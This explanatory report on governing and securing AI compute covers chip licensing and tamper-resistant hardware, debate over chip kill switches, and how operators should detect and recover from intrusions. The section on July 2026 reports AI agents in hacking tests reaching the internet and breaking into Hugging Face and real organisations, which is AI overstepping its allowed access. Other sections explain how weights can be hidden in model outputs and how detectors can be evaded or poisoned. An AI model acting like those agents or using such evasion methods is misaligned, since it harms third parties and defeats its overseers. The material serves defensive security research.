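| Using a licence twice | A record of used licence numbers | Protected memory may be scarce |
| Sharing a licence between chips | A unique identity in each chip | The owner might find a way to change the identity |
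| Interfering with the cycle counter | Several counters that have to agree | Physical tampering is hard to rule out |
| Stealing the regulator's signing key | Signatures from several regulators | A thief could steal the manufacturer's firmware key instead |

The shortage of protected memory limits how quickly a regulator can stop a chip from running. Petrie proposes recording used licences in tiny fuses that a chip can blow only once, and estimates that a chip may have tens or hundreds to spare. If a chip had 100 fuses for a five-year working life and used one per licence, each licence would have to last about 18 days, so the chip could run for up to 18 days after being revoked. Alternatively, the chip could produce a random number each time it starts and wait for the regulator to sign it. This needs no record of old licences, but the owner has to contact the regulator at every start.

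Physical attacks are less of a threat to licensing than to a secret model, because an owner who wants a large amount of computing power has to defeat the licence on every chip. O'Gara and colleagues write that leading developers typically train on more than 100,000 chips. If tampering took an hour per chip, one technician would need about 50 years of full-time work to tamper with 100,000 chips. The threat would be far more serious if the owner could use software to exploit a flaw on every chip at once, or if an attacker needed only a few chips, for example to run a stolen model instead of training a new one.

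In 2024 Petrie estimated that a manufacturer could build a proof of concept in three months, build a sturdier version in six, and have the system on existing chips within a year. Nvidia's public description of its H100 suggested that the chip already had the most important features, including secure boot and protection against loading older firmware. A version with stronger hardware would take two to four years. Petrie says these estimates are rough because manufacturers don't publish the details of their designs.

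*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "pause button" for governments or a treaty body, based on the same idea. Officials could stop large training runs by declining to renew licences, even after the chips had been sold. The proposal would count arithmetic operations instead of clock cycles, which better suits a limit on the size of a training run. The paper concedes that well-resourced attackers might tamper with a firmware-only version.

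### Guarantees about what a chip is doing

A cycle count can't show whether a chip is summarising patients' notes or training a dangerous model. Petrie and Aarne describe flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), which would let the rules depend on the work the chip is doing. For instance, a developer could promise to limit its training to a certain amount, and the hardware could confirm this to a rival or a government without revealing anything else about the model.

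The design has two main parts. A small guarantee processor beside or inside the accelerator monitors the accelerator's activity through its memory, network traffic or power use. It checks this activity against the agreed rules and signs a certificate if the work complies. A secure enclosure surrounds both chips to stop the owner from disconnecting the guarantee processor or feeding it false readings.

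Petrie and Aarne would put the guarantee processor on the only path by which data can enter or leave the accelerator, so that it could block forbidden work as well as report it. They call this an interlock. The interlock would also encrypt data passing between accelerators, so it could control which chips work together. They estimate that encrypting the fast links between H100 chips would take computing power equal to about 3% of each chip's own, and that encrypting all data moving in and out of an H100's main memory would take about 11%.

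The enclosure could either reveal tampering or disable the accelerator in response to it. A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that someone has opened it, like a seal on a medicine bottle. This is enough if inspectors visit before anything terrible can happen. A tamper-responsive enclosure has sensors, such as a fine mesh of wires in its walls, and permanently disables the accelerator when they detect a break. It might send a surge of voltage through the chip, trigger thousands of tiny one-time switches, or set off a material that burns hot enough to destroy the circuits.

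Permanent destruction makes false alarms expensive. AI chips are also difficult to seal because a single chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure without giving an attacker a way in. The sensors need a battery to keep working when someone unplugs the machine. Putting many accelerators in one large enclosure would be quicker to design, but technicians couldn't open it to replace a broken chip, and a single breach would expose them all.

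Smaller devices that protect cryptographic keys already use such enclosures. Petrie and Aarne found four of these devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US security standard. They knew of no publicly reported break of any of the four, although an older IBM device had failed. They still think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available. The cost per device is unknown but important, because a state might pay $100,000 to open one device but not $100,000 each to open 100,000 of them.

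They compare four ways of adding guarantees to accelerators:

| Where the guarantee runs | How soon | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Software in a TEE | Soonest | Can report on work but can't prevent it |
| Firmware on existing chips | Soon, with the manufacturer's help | Limited by the chip's existing physical protection |
| Extra hardware fitted to existing accelerators | Sooner than a new chip design | Easier to detach or deceive |
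| Hardware built into new accelerators | 3.7–7.9 years to displace older chips | Needs a redesign by each manufacturer |

The estimate for built-in hardware includes 1 to 4 years to change all the leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for the most advanced work. Even if manufacturers had begun when the paper appeared in April 2025, they would not have finished the change before the end of 2028. Petrie and Aarne concentrate on the faster options because they wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027, given how many data centres companies plan to build before 2030. One existing prototype measures power use in detail, which is only a small part of the full design.

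### The argument over kill switches in chips

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train large models, rejects any built-in means of disabling its chips. Its chief security officer, David Reber, set out this position in August 2025 in Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reported that Chinese regulators had recently summoned the company over alleged security risks in its chips. Nvidia was therefore reassuring its Chinese customers as well as arguing with American politicians.

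Reber mainly argues that a remote switch gives attackers a single target. Nvidia's chips run in hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, and anyone who took control of the switch could stop them all. He also argues that customers would lose trust in American technology. Nvidia accepts optional tools that users control, such as a way to wipe a lost phone, but opposes permanent hardware controls that work without the owner's consent.

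He cites the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It encrypted messages but gave the government a way to read them, and researchers soon found serious flaws in it. The comparison is only partly apt, because the Clipper chip put people's secrets at risk, whereas a licence check need not reveal any data. But both depend on a central authority that everyone has to trust, and if a licensing authority failed, thousands of machines could stop working.

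The proposals also differ from the secret backdoor that Nvidia describes. Buyers would know about the licence, and Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor's design to be public so that outsiders can check it for hidden controls. Any change to its rules would need approval from several parties named in advance. Petrie would also require several regulators to sign each licence, perhaps two out of three. This makes licences harder to forge, but it offers less protection against the harm Nvidia fears most. An attacker could stop chips without forging anything, by keeping the regulators from issuing licences. Under a two-out-of-three rule, the attacker would have to stop two of them from signing.

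O'Gara and colleagues argue for hardware controls. Anyone can copy software and data, but advanced chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make. If a licence requirement could make smuggled chips useless, governments might not need such broad export controls, and manufacturers could sell to more countries. Rival states might also accept limits on AI more readily if each could verify that the other was complying. The controls would affect few devices, because fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2023 were data-centre AI chips.

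That last figure is a better answer to Nvidia's point about scanners and cars than to its point about critical services, because a hospital that relies on a model in a data centre depends on the chips that the proposals cover. O'Gara and colleagues do not recommend licensing all AI chips now. They present it as an option if the risks come to justify it, or for less trusted buyers, and say that tamper resistance and privacy both need more research.

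Petrie notes that in 2021 Nvidia limited how well some of its chips could mine cryptocurrency, and thinks a licence check would probably be simpler because it doesn't have to recognise what the chip is doing. This supports the claim that Nvidia could build a licence check, but it remains unclear whether anyone could run the licensing system safely for years. Petrie's paper also proposes a design but doesn't test it on a real chip.

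### What the Chip Security Act would do

The US Chip Security Act deals with locating chips, not disabling them. Its supporters want to stop chips from being smuggled to China. *Action Alert* (2026), from FDD Action, which lobbied for the bill, cites press reports that smugglers took more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China in three months. It argues that the Commerce Department can't keep up without technical help.

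Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. One of its sponsors, Bill Foster, also wanted at the time to stop chips from starting without the proper export licence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, but the bill left that out. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that carrying it out would cost about $12 million up to 2031.

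Huizenga (2026) offered a June 2026 version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, as an addition to the annual defence bill. It says that nothing in it directs the Commerce Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would make a chip work only in certain places.) This is not a ban, because the Secretary may still have other powers to require such a mechanism. The text also exempts chips inside the United States.

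Under that text, a company could account for its exported chips through inspections, through regular declarations by a trusted firm, or by having the chips answer a signal. In the signal method, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes it, a server at a known location contacts the chip, which replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. The time the reply takes limits how far away the chip can be. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that completes the round trip within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply to make a chip seem more distant, but can't make it seem closer.

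In March 2026 the chip industry's US trade association objected even to these requirements, calling them new, untested and potentially unworkable. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could certainly meet them but never put this in writing, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Nvidia did not comment. Trade groups have also argued that compulsory tracking would discourage foreign buyers and help Chinese competitors, as Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* reported.

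Nvidia itself weakened the technical objection on 30 November 2026, when it said it would require some overseas cloud companies to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the identity and location of their chips. The software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The announcement came days before senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about how the company's chips had reached China.

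By then the Senate had put the Act in its version of the defence bill, as The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November. In early December the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to include it in the final version. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, described the changes to the measures as minimal, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

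If the Act becomes law, officials may learn that a chip has gone missing, but the chip will keep working. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. It would require a licence to operate advanced chips, and each chip would have to check its licence before going online.

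## When should a detected intrusion shut an AI system down?

Most security alarms on a busy service are false, even when the detector is very accurate. An operator can still end a single session automatically, because an innocent user can log straight back in. Stopping a whole model cuts off everyone who relies on it, so it requires stronger evidence or a person's judgement, unless the intruder could do enormous harm during the delay.

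### What an operator can watch

| Signal | What it suggests | A possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual use of a credential | Someone has stolen it | A nurse is covering a night shift |
| Queries typical of model copying | A customer is collecting answers to train an imitation | A researcher is running a standard set of test questions |
| Large outbound transfers | Someone is taking the weights | A backup is running |
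| Failed attestation | The machine is running unapproved software | Nobody added the latest update to the approved list |
| A tripped tamper sensor | Someone is opening the hardware | A technician knocked the case |

James Anderson, an early writer on computer security, suggested four signs of a stolen account: use at odd hours, unusually frequent use, an unusual volume of data, and unusual patterns of access to programs or data (quoted in Axelsson, 1999, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*). If a nurse's account usually makes 40 requests a day about ward 6, then 900 requests at 3 a.m. about other wards would show all four signs. Checking for these signs would not catch a thief who used the account as she usually does.

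Failed attestation is more clear-cut because it proves that the software is not an approved version, but it doesn't prove that an intruder changed it. Similarly, a tamper sensor can't distinguish a burglar from a careless technician.

### Detecting a customer who is copying the model

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities by training their own models on its answers. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which might not stand out among business customers.

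Each query in such a campaign can look ordinary, so Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, tested queries in groups of 1,500. Their detector first converts each query into a list of numbers, so that queries with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then compares the new group with a sample of normal queries:

difference = (average similarity within the new group) + (average similarity within the normal sample) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

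If the new group resembles normal traffic, the terms nearly cancel out. The operator can set the alarm level without any examples of attacks, by comparing many pairs of normal groups and picking a value that 95% of the results stay below.

Liu and colleagues tried this on 14 pairings of attack queries with normal ones:

| Attacker's share of the queries | Groups that raised an alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
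| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

These results are good for such a simple method. PRADA, an older detector designed for image models, flagged 51.6% of innocent users and only 49.0% of attackers when Liu and colleagues applied it to text. At a million queries a day, the new detector would check about 670 groups and raise about two false alarms.

However, the method needs large groups of queries. In a smaller test where attackers sent 5% of the queries, it caught 74.4% of groups of 1,500 but only 1.2% of groups of 100. An average account in Anthropic's case would not have filled half a group, so the operator would have to pool queries from many accounts, and an alarm would not identify which accounts were responsible.

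Banning accounts one at a time may not achieve much. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic said that new accounts replaced the banned ones, and that one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed in unrelated requests to hide the copying. Stopping the model would have ended the copying but cut off every honest customer. Anthropic instead tightened its checks on the kinds of account it considered vulnerable and took steps to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models.

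### Detecting weights hidden in answers

A thief who copies a model's weights openly has to move a very large file, so an operator can watch for unusual volumes of outgoing data. An intruder who controls the server running the model can instead hide the weights in the model's answers. For example, when two words fit equally well, the intruder could send "begin" to mean 0 and "start" to mean 1.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, proposed detecting the theft of a model's weights by replaying requests on a second, trusted server. A language model picks each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. With the same seed, the trusted server should pick the same tokens, so a different token in the original answer is suspicious. They estimated that for a one-terabyte model on a service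 sending out about a terabyte a day, the check would lengthen the theft from about one day to more than 200 days. The paper is inconsistent about the false alarm rate, giving it as under 1% in one place and 0.01% in another.

How fast the weights leak affects whether a person has time to decide on a shutdown. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of 10,000 compromised servers that each leak one ten-thousandth of the model. The theft could finish before anyone reacted, so only an automatic response could stop it. A leak that takes days or weeks leaves time to investigate, and one that takes years may give the thief an outdated model.

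Replaying an answer doesn't always reproduce it exactly, because tiny rounding differences between machines can tip a close choice between two tokens. In tests on four models by Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, between 41% and 87% of innocent answers contained at least one mismatch. They therefore looked for mismatches where the choice had not been close, and added up the evidence over many answers:

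new score = old score × (1 + λ × (A − q))

A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. The operator measures in advance how often innocent answers contain one, and q is a cautious upper estimate of that rate. λ sets how strongly each answer changes the score. If q is 10% and λ is 5, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 5.5 and a clean one halves it. Starting from 1, four suspicious answers in a row would raise the score to 915, past the alarm level of 200. The full method averages seven such scores, each with a different definition of a close choice.

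An ordinary test with a 1% chance of a false alarm would almost certainly raise one eventually if the operator repeated it after every answer. This method keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%, however long it runs, as long as the traffic, model and software stay like those used for calibration. An operator could reasonably let such an alarm trigger an automatic response.

The method caught the simpler of two attacks in every simulated stream of answers, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, and raised no false alarms. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tested a rule based on Rinberg and colleagues' work, which raised an alarm at the first token classed as dangerous. This rule never detected the simpler attack and flagged nearly every harmless stream. Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to combine their warnings over time, so this tested one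 way to use their method.

In the harder attack, the intruder also knows the seed and alters only close choices. At the highest leak rate tested, the new method caught this in every stream on two models but in almost none on the other two. On one of those two, a leak of about 0.03 bits per token went undetected for 250 answers. At that rate, leaking a one-terabyte model would take about 260 trillion tokens, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400, or around 30 answers of the length tested. An intruder who could read the key that protects the stored weights could therefore leak it before any alarm sounded.

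### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a service handles a million sessions a day, of which 10 are hostile. Its detector catches 99% of hostile sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent ones.

| | Sessions | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 10 | 9.9 |
| Innocent | 999,990 | about 1,000 |

The share of alarms that are real is:

9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1%

If an AI system handles a million innocent sessions and 10 hostile ones, a detector that wrongly flags one innocent session in 1,000 will raise about 1,000 false alarms. Even if it also catches all 10 hostile sessions, about 99% of its alarms will be false, although it judges more than 99% of sessions correctly. To make half of the alarms real, the operator would have to cut the false-alarm rate a hundredfold, to one in 100,000.

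Axelsson reached a similar result for a small office network in 1999. He assumed a million log entries a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten entries. With a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real even if the detector caught everything. He thought staff would soon learn to ignore such alarms, and doubted that any detector could achieve a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 and still catch more than half of intrusions. His figures for intrusions were guesses, but the conclusion holds whenever hostile activity is rare.

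In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which Claude models had got into the systems of real organisations, as Alspach (2026) reported in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*. The example detector would have raised about 141 false alarms to catch those six runs, so about 4% of its alarms would have been real. These were tests of hacking ability, so serious incidents are probably rarer among ordinary customers.

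In the million-session example, a service that stopped its model at every alarm would face a false shutdown every 86 seconds on average. To limit false shutdowns to one a year, the detector could wrongly flag no more than one innocent session in 365 million. People could check the alarms first, but this would be expensive. Checking 1,000 alarms a day at five minutes each would take 83 hours of work a day, enough for ten full-time staff.

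The operator could also require two signals before acting, such as odd use of a credential and odd queries. If each signal wrongly flagged 0.1% of innocent sessions, independently of the other, both would flag only about one innocent session a day. If each caught 99% of hostile sessions, both would flag 98% of them, and about 91% of the double alarms would be real. But the signals are unlikely to be fully independent. If the hospital installs new software, for instance, both its logins and its queries may change on the same morning.

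### Choosing a response

An automatic response is worthwhile if the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs the harm it is likely to cause:

p × (harm prevented if the alarm is real) > (1 − p) × (harm caused if it is false)

If an alarm has a 1% chance of being real, the harm a shutdown would prevent has to be about 100 times the harm of a mistaken one. Ending a nurse's session may well meet that test, since a mistake takes a minute or two of her time and a thief could copy a whole ward's records. Stopping a model that a thousand hospitals use would probably fail it. Stopping the model is easier to justify if it is itself breaking into other networks, or if the alarm is much more reliable.

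| Response | Speed | How to undo it | Harm if mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| End a session | Seconds | The user logs in again | Lost time and unsaved work |
| Revoke a credential | Seconds for an API key; minutes if a signed token has to expire | Issue a new one | One user loses access, or a whole customer if its staff share a key |
| Disable a capability | Seconds to minutes, if the developer has prepared for it | Switch it back on | Everyone loses one function |
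| Stop the model | Minutes or longer, depending on how many copies are running | Restart it after checks | Everyone loses the service |
| Erase the keys | Almost instant on each machine | Send the keys again, if a copy exists elsewhere | A long outage, or permanent loss if there is no other copy |

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is costly, while ignoring signals makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise. An operator of an AI service can similarly take a small step first and a larger one only if more evidence arrives.

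For example, the first alarm about a nurse's account might end her session and ask her to log in again with a second factor. If the odd behaviour continued, the service would revoke her credential. If many accounts behaved the same way, it might disable the capability they were all using and alert a person. A strong sign that weights were leaving one server would justify cutting off that server immediately, since other servers could take over its work. Only a person would shut down the whole model, except in emergencies the operator had defined in advance, such as weights leaving many servers at once. An AI system must never have access to the switch that stops it.

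### How long detection took in July 2026

A fast switch is of little use if the alarm comes late. The dates of the Hugging Face breach come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a technical report that OpenAI published alongside it:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert at OpenAI leads staff to a hacking test; they advise that it need not stop |
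| 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI takes a compromised part of its test system offline |
| 7–8 July | Tests resume, and the agents get back onto the internet |
| 11–13 July | The agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of credentials leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |

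The alert that led OpenAI to the answer came on 19 July, six days after the break-in at Hugging Face ended, so even an instant shutdown would have been too late to stop it. The earlier alerts gave OpenAI better chances to act. In June its staff investigated the alarm and let the test continue, and in July the company fixed the faults it had found but restarted the tests within days. OpenAI has said that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

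Stopping an internal test would have inconvenienced only a few researchers, so by the rule above, fairly weak evidence would have justified it. Anthropic later stopped its own tests on 23 July, the day it began reviewing them, after finding evidence that its models might have reached the internet. But the earliest break-in dated from April, so it had gone undetected for about three months.

Hugging Face found its intruder sooner. It uses language models to sort through security alerts, and a combination of alerts exposed the attack. The attack ran over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches someone within minutes on any day.

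### Lockouts and erased keys

Engineers have long built some devices to disable themselves without waiting for a person. A permissive action link is a lock in a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without the right code. Some versions allow only a limited number of wrong codes before they lock or disable the weapon. A thief who tried one six-digit code every second would get through all million possibilities in under 12 days. With only ten tries, the thief's chance of success would be one in 100,000.

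This automatic response works well because false alarms should be rare. An authorised crew has the code and is unlikely to get it wrong many times in a row. The lockout is also hard to trigger from a distance, because a thief has to reach the weapon before entering any codes. A chip that holds the key to a locked model could limit wrong attempts in the same way. Lockouts suit online accounts less well, because anyone who knew a nurse's username could lock her out by entering wrong passwords from another country. An online service can instead increase the waiting time after each wrong attempt.

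Devices that protect cryptographic keys offer another precedent. Under the FIPS 140 standard, a device at the second-highest level must erase its unprotected keys if someone opens a removable cover. At the highest level, it must detect attempts to break in from any direction and protect itself against abnormal temperatures and voltages, which attackers can use to cause faults.

Erasing a key is easier to undo than destroying a chip. If a sensor in the hospital's server trips by mistake, the developer can inspect the machine and send the key again, so the hospital might lose the model for only a day. Key erasure is therefore a reasonable automatic response to tampering, as long as another copy of the key exists somewhere the intruder can't reach.

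### When stopping is the dangerous choice

If a hospital shuts down a model that only summarises notes, staff can read the notes themselves. Shutting down is riskier for a model that monitors patients' heart rhythms and calls a nurse when one becomes dangerous. If that model shuts down automatically whenever an intrusion is detected, a patient might die because of a false report of a stolen password. The hospital could instead cut the model's outside connections and let it keep monitoring, while a simpler monitor takes over the alarms and staff check the patients.

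A self-driving car at 110 kilometres an hour travels about 30 metres a second, so switching off its driving model could cause the accident the shutdown was meant to prevent. The car needs a separate program that can slow down and pull over safely. Revoking permission should make the car complete this manoeuvre and then prevent it from starting another trip.

The decision is even harder for military systems, because an enemy is most likely to attack them when they are needed most. If a missile-warning system shut down at the first sign of an intrusion, an enemy could disable it by causing one. A commander might prefer to keep using a system that may be compromised and check its warnings against other sensors. A weapon that can fire by itself should shut down, because losing control of it may be worse than going without it.

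Any automatic shutdown lets an attacker disrupt a service without stealing anything. An attacker could open cheap accounts and send queries that look like model copying until the service shut itself down. A more patient attacker could corrupt the sample of normal traffic that the detector relies on. When Liu and colleagues replaced 5% of their detector's normal sample with attack queries, the share of innocent groups that set off false alarms rose from 1.1% to 62.7%. Replacing 10% raised it to 93.9%. If that detector had triggered shutdowns automatically, the service would have gone down almost at once.

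False alarms can also make a real break-in easier. Axelsson mentions a belief among burglars that the best time to get past an alarm system is during the working day, when guards are used to false alarms. An attacker could repeatedly set off alarms until the staff turned off the automatic response, and then attack.

Operators can make it harder for attackers to trigger a shutdown on purpose by limiting each response to the source of the signal. If an attacker's odd queries end only the attacker's own sessions, the attacker gains little by sending them. Operators can also limit the number of large automatic stops in an hour and have a person decide whether to make any more. But an attacker could deliberately use up that limit, so someone with the authority to stop the system has to be on duty at all times.

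## How is an AI system restored after an intrusion?

Switching a compromised AI system off and on usually leaves the intruder's changes in place. To restore the system, the operator has to replace everything the intruder could have altered, starting with the lowest-level code, and then prove to the key holder that the machine is clean.

### What survives a restart

A restart clears a machine's working memory, which removes any malicious program that existed only there. An intruder who has spent a week in the hospital's server could have changed much more than that:

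| What the intruder has | Why it survives a restart | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Altered weights | The machine reloads the same file from its disk | A clean copy with the right hash |
| Changed settings, such as where the server sends its logs | The disk holds these too | Settings from a reviewed copy |
| False notes in an agent's memory | The agent reads its saved notes before each task | Deleting or reviewing notes written since the break-in |
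| A stolen credential | It works from the intruder's own computer | Revoking it and issuing a new one |
| Altered firmware | It runs before any other software at every start | Firmware from a copy the intruder couldn't reach |

An agent's memory is especially hard to check. Suppose the intruder adds a note telling the hospital's agent to send a copy of every discharge summary to an outside address. The memory is supposed to change every day, so the staff have no approved hash to compare it with. If they can't tell which notes are false, they may have to delete everything added since the break-in, including some useful notes.

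Firmware is also hard to check, because a computer contains so much of it. According to *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017), one machine may have tens or hundreds of small controllers with their own programmable firmware, including those in its disks, network cards and graphics processors. An intruder who alters this code can hide below the operating system or make the machine permanently unusable.

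### The order of restoration

Each layer of a computer depends on the one below it, so the operator should repair the lowest layer first:

1. Isolate the machine. Staff cut its connections and revoke its credentials, so that the intruder can't interfere with the repair.
2. Preserve the evidence. They copy the memory, disks and logs before overwriting anything. Memory comes first, because its contents disappear when the power goes off.
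3. Restore the firmware. Hostile firmware could alter any software that staff installed on top of it.
4. Reload signed software and weights.
5. Replace keys and credentials. If staff put new keys on the machine before cleaning it, the intruder's software could read them.
6. Attest again. The key server releases the new key to the weights only after the machine passes a fresh attestation.
7. Resume in stages, with the least dangerous work first.

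In step 4, staff should check the file's signature and also compare the file with a hash recorded elsewhere before the break-in. An intruder who reached the developer's signing server could have signed altered weights.

They also need to know when the break-in happened. If the intruder got in on 3 March and nobody noticed until 20 May, a backup from 1 May may contain the intruder's changes. A backup from February is safer but lacks three months of legitimate work. Good logs can narrow down the date. NIST's *Data Integrity*, a draft guide to recovering corrupted data, included auditing in its test laboratory to help with recovery and investigation.

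None of these steps recovers weights that the intruder has already copied.

### Protect, detect and recover

Regenscheid wrote his guidelines as a draft for NIST, and NIST published the final version as SP 800-193 in May 2018. The draft sets out three tasks for a machine's firmware:

- protection, which prevents unauthorised changes
- detection, which finds changes that got through
- recovery, which restores the firmware and its essential settings to a good state

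A machine that can only protect its firmware and detect corruption may have to stop and wait for an administrator. If it can also recover, it might keep a backup of its firmware in a separate memory chip and reinstall it automatically. OpenPROT's *Firmware Resiliency*, a newer open specification, uses the same three tasks of protection, detection and recovery.

All three depend on a root of trust, a small component that the rest of the machine has to rely on because nothing else can detect its misbehaviour. Manufacturers usually make it impossible to change, or design it to accept only changes whose signatures it has checked.

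Regenscheid also distinguishes authentic updates, which come unaltered from the manufacturer, from authorised ones, which the machine's owner has permitted. If the manufacturer fixed a serious flaw in version 8 of its firmware, an intruder could bring the flaw back by reinstalling version 7, which still carries the manufacturer's genuine signature. The machine therefore also has to check the version number and reject anything older than the version it has.

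This check can hinder a recovery, because the owner may have a good reason to return to version 8 if version 9 turns out to be faulty. The draft suggests a special process for such cases, which might require someone to be at the machine, for example to press a button. Approval through a remote console doesn't count as physical presence, and neither does any signal that malicious software could imitate. However, a dishonest administrator at the machine can also use this process to return to an older version.

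The backup copy also needs to be updated after a security fix. Otherwise, automatic recovery will reinstall the flaw that let the intruder in.

SP 800-193 does not cover model weights, but the same problem arises with them. An old version of a model may have a valid signature but weaker safeguards, so the developer needs a list of versions that operators may still load.

### A reset that hostile software can't prevent

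An administrator usually relies on a machine's existing software to update it. An intruder who controls that software can make it ignore the update and report success. *Dominance as a New Trusted Computing Primitive for the Internet of Things* (Xu, Huber and colleagues, 2019) presents CIDER, a system designed to let an administrator update small connected devices, such as traffic-light controllers, even when an intruder controls their software.

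CIDER adapts the watchdog timer, a simple circuit that resets a device unless its software regularly signals that it is still working. Hostile software can send that signal too, so CIDER's authenticated watchdog timer accepts only signed permission from the owner's server:

1. When the device starts, a small recovery program runs first. It asks the server whether the installed software is approved. If it isn't, the device downloads and installs an approved version.
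2. The recovery program locks its own code against changes. Only a reset can undo this lock.
3. The program starts the timer, set to a day for example, and hands over to the ordinary software.
4. Before the time runs out, the ordinary software gets a one-time number from the timer and sends it to the server with a signed report of what the device is running.
5. If the server approves, it signs a ticket containing the one-time number and some extra time. The timer checks the ticket and adds the time.
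6. If no valid ticket arrives, the timer resets the device and the recovery program runs again.

With CIDER, the owner can recover a device by withholding its tickets, and CIDER then replaces the device's software. An expiring licence also lapses unless it is renewed, but this only stops the model.

Contacting the server at every start would be slow, so the ordinary software can collect a second kind of ticket in advance for the next start. This means software the owner no longer approves may still start after one more reset. If the timer and its tickets last a day, that software could run for about two days after the owner rejects it.

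Xu and colleagues built prototypes on three boards and measured how many seconds each took to start:

| Board | Without CIDER | With a ticket for this start | Without a ticket | Installing an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HummingBoard Edge, about $240 | 0.98 | 1.25 | 6.42 | 15.60 |
| Raspberry Pi Compute Module 3, about $35 | 1.25 | 1.73 | 8.61 | 20.80 |
| Nucleo-L476RG, about $15 | 0.01 | 4.35 | 17.50 | 30.20 |

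Once the boards were running, fetching a new ticket every minute slowed their programs by only 0.28–0.64%. The timer used a separate chip that costs less than $3. But the update in the test was 4 kilobytes, while a one-terabyte model would take at least 13 minutes to download at ten gigabits a second.

The tests measured speed and compatibility with existing software, but did not include an attack. Xu and colleagues also assumed that the owner's server is secure and that an attacker can't block the network indefinitely. In *Regaining Dominance in CIDER and Lazarus*, Al Atiiq and Gehrmann (2024) challenged the claim that recovery is unconditional. They examined CIDER and its successor, Lazarus (*The Lazarus Effect*, 2020), which runs the timer in a protected part of the main processor. They found that attackers could easily make devices unavailable by manipulating the tickets, and that a flaw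 in the trusted code could let attackers prevent recovery.

Al Atiiq and Gehrmann's design checks whether a missing ticket is due to a network problem or to an attack on the device. During an attack, the device can run a minimal version of its job. With this design, a device under a network attack was available 99.95% of the time, compared with 1.66% with Lazarus. The 99.95% includes time in the minimal mode, which is reasonable for a device whose basic function matters most, such as the hospital's heart monitor.

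None of these studies tested an AI server. Many servers in data centres already contain something similar, a separate management processor that lets administrators reinstall software whatever state the server is in. But that processor runs its own firmware, which an intruder could also attack. CIDER's timer runs a much smaller program, with about 200 lines of control code plus a library for checking signatures.

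Neither approach would stop a customer who owns the machine, because the customer can cut the wire between the timer and the processor.

### Repairing weights while the model runs

Reloading a clean copy of the weights takes time, and the delay may be too long for a model that monitors patients. *RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to limit the damage in the meantime.

The defence was designed against an attack that changes a few bits of a model's weights in a computer's main memory. Repeatedly accessing one row of memory cells can flip bits in neighbouring rows, and an attacker can choose the bits that do the most harm. If a machine stores a weight of 5 in eight bits as 00000101, flipping the first bit gives 10000101, which represents −123. Ten bit flips reduced the accuracy of ResNet-18, an image classifier with over 11 million weights, from 69.79% to 0.18%.

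RADAR divides the weights into groups and calculates a two-bit checksum for each one:

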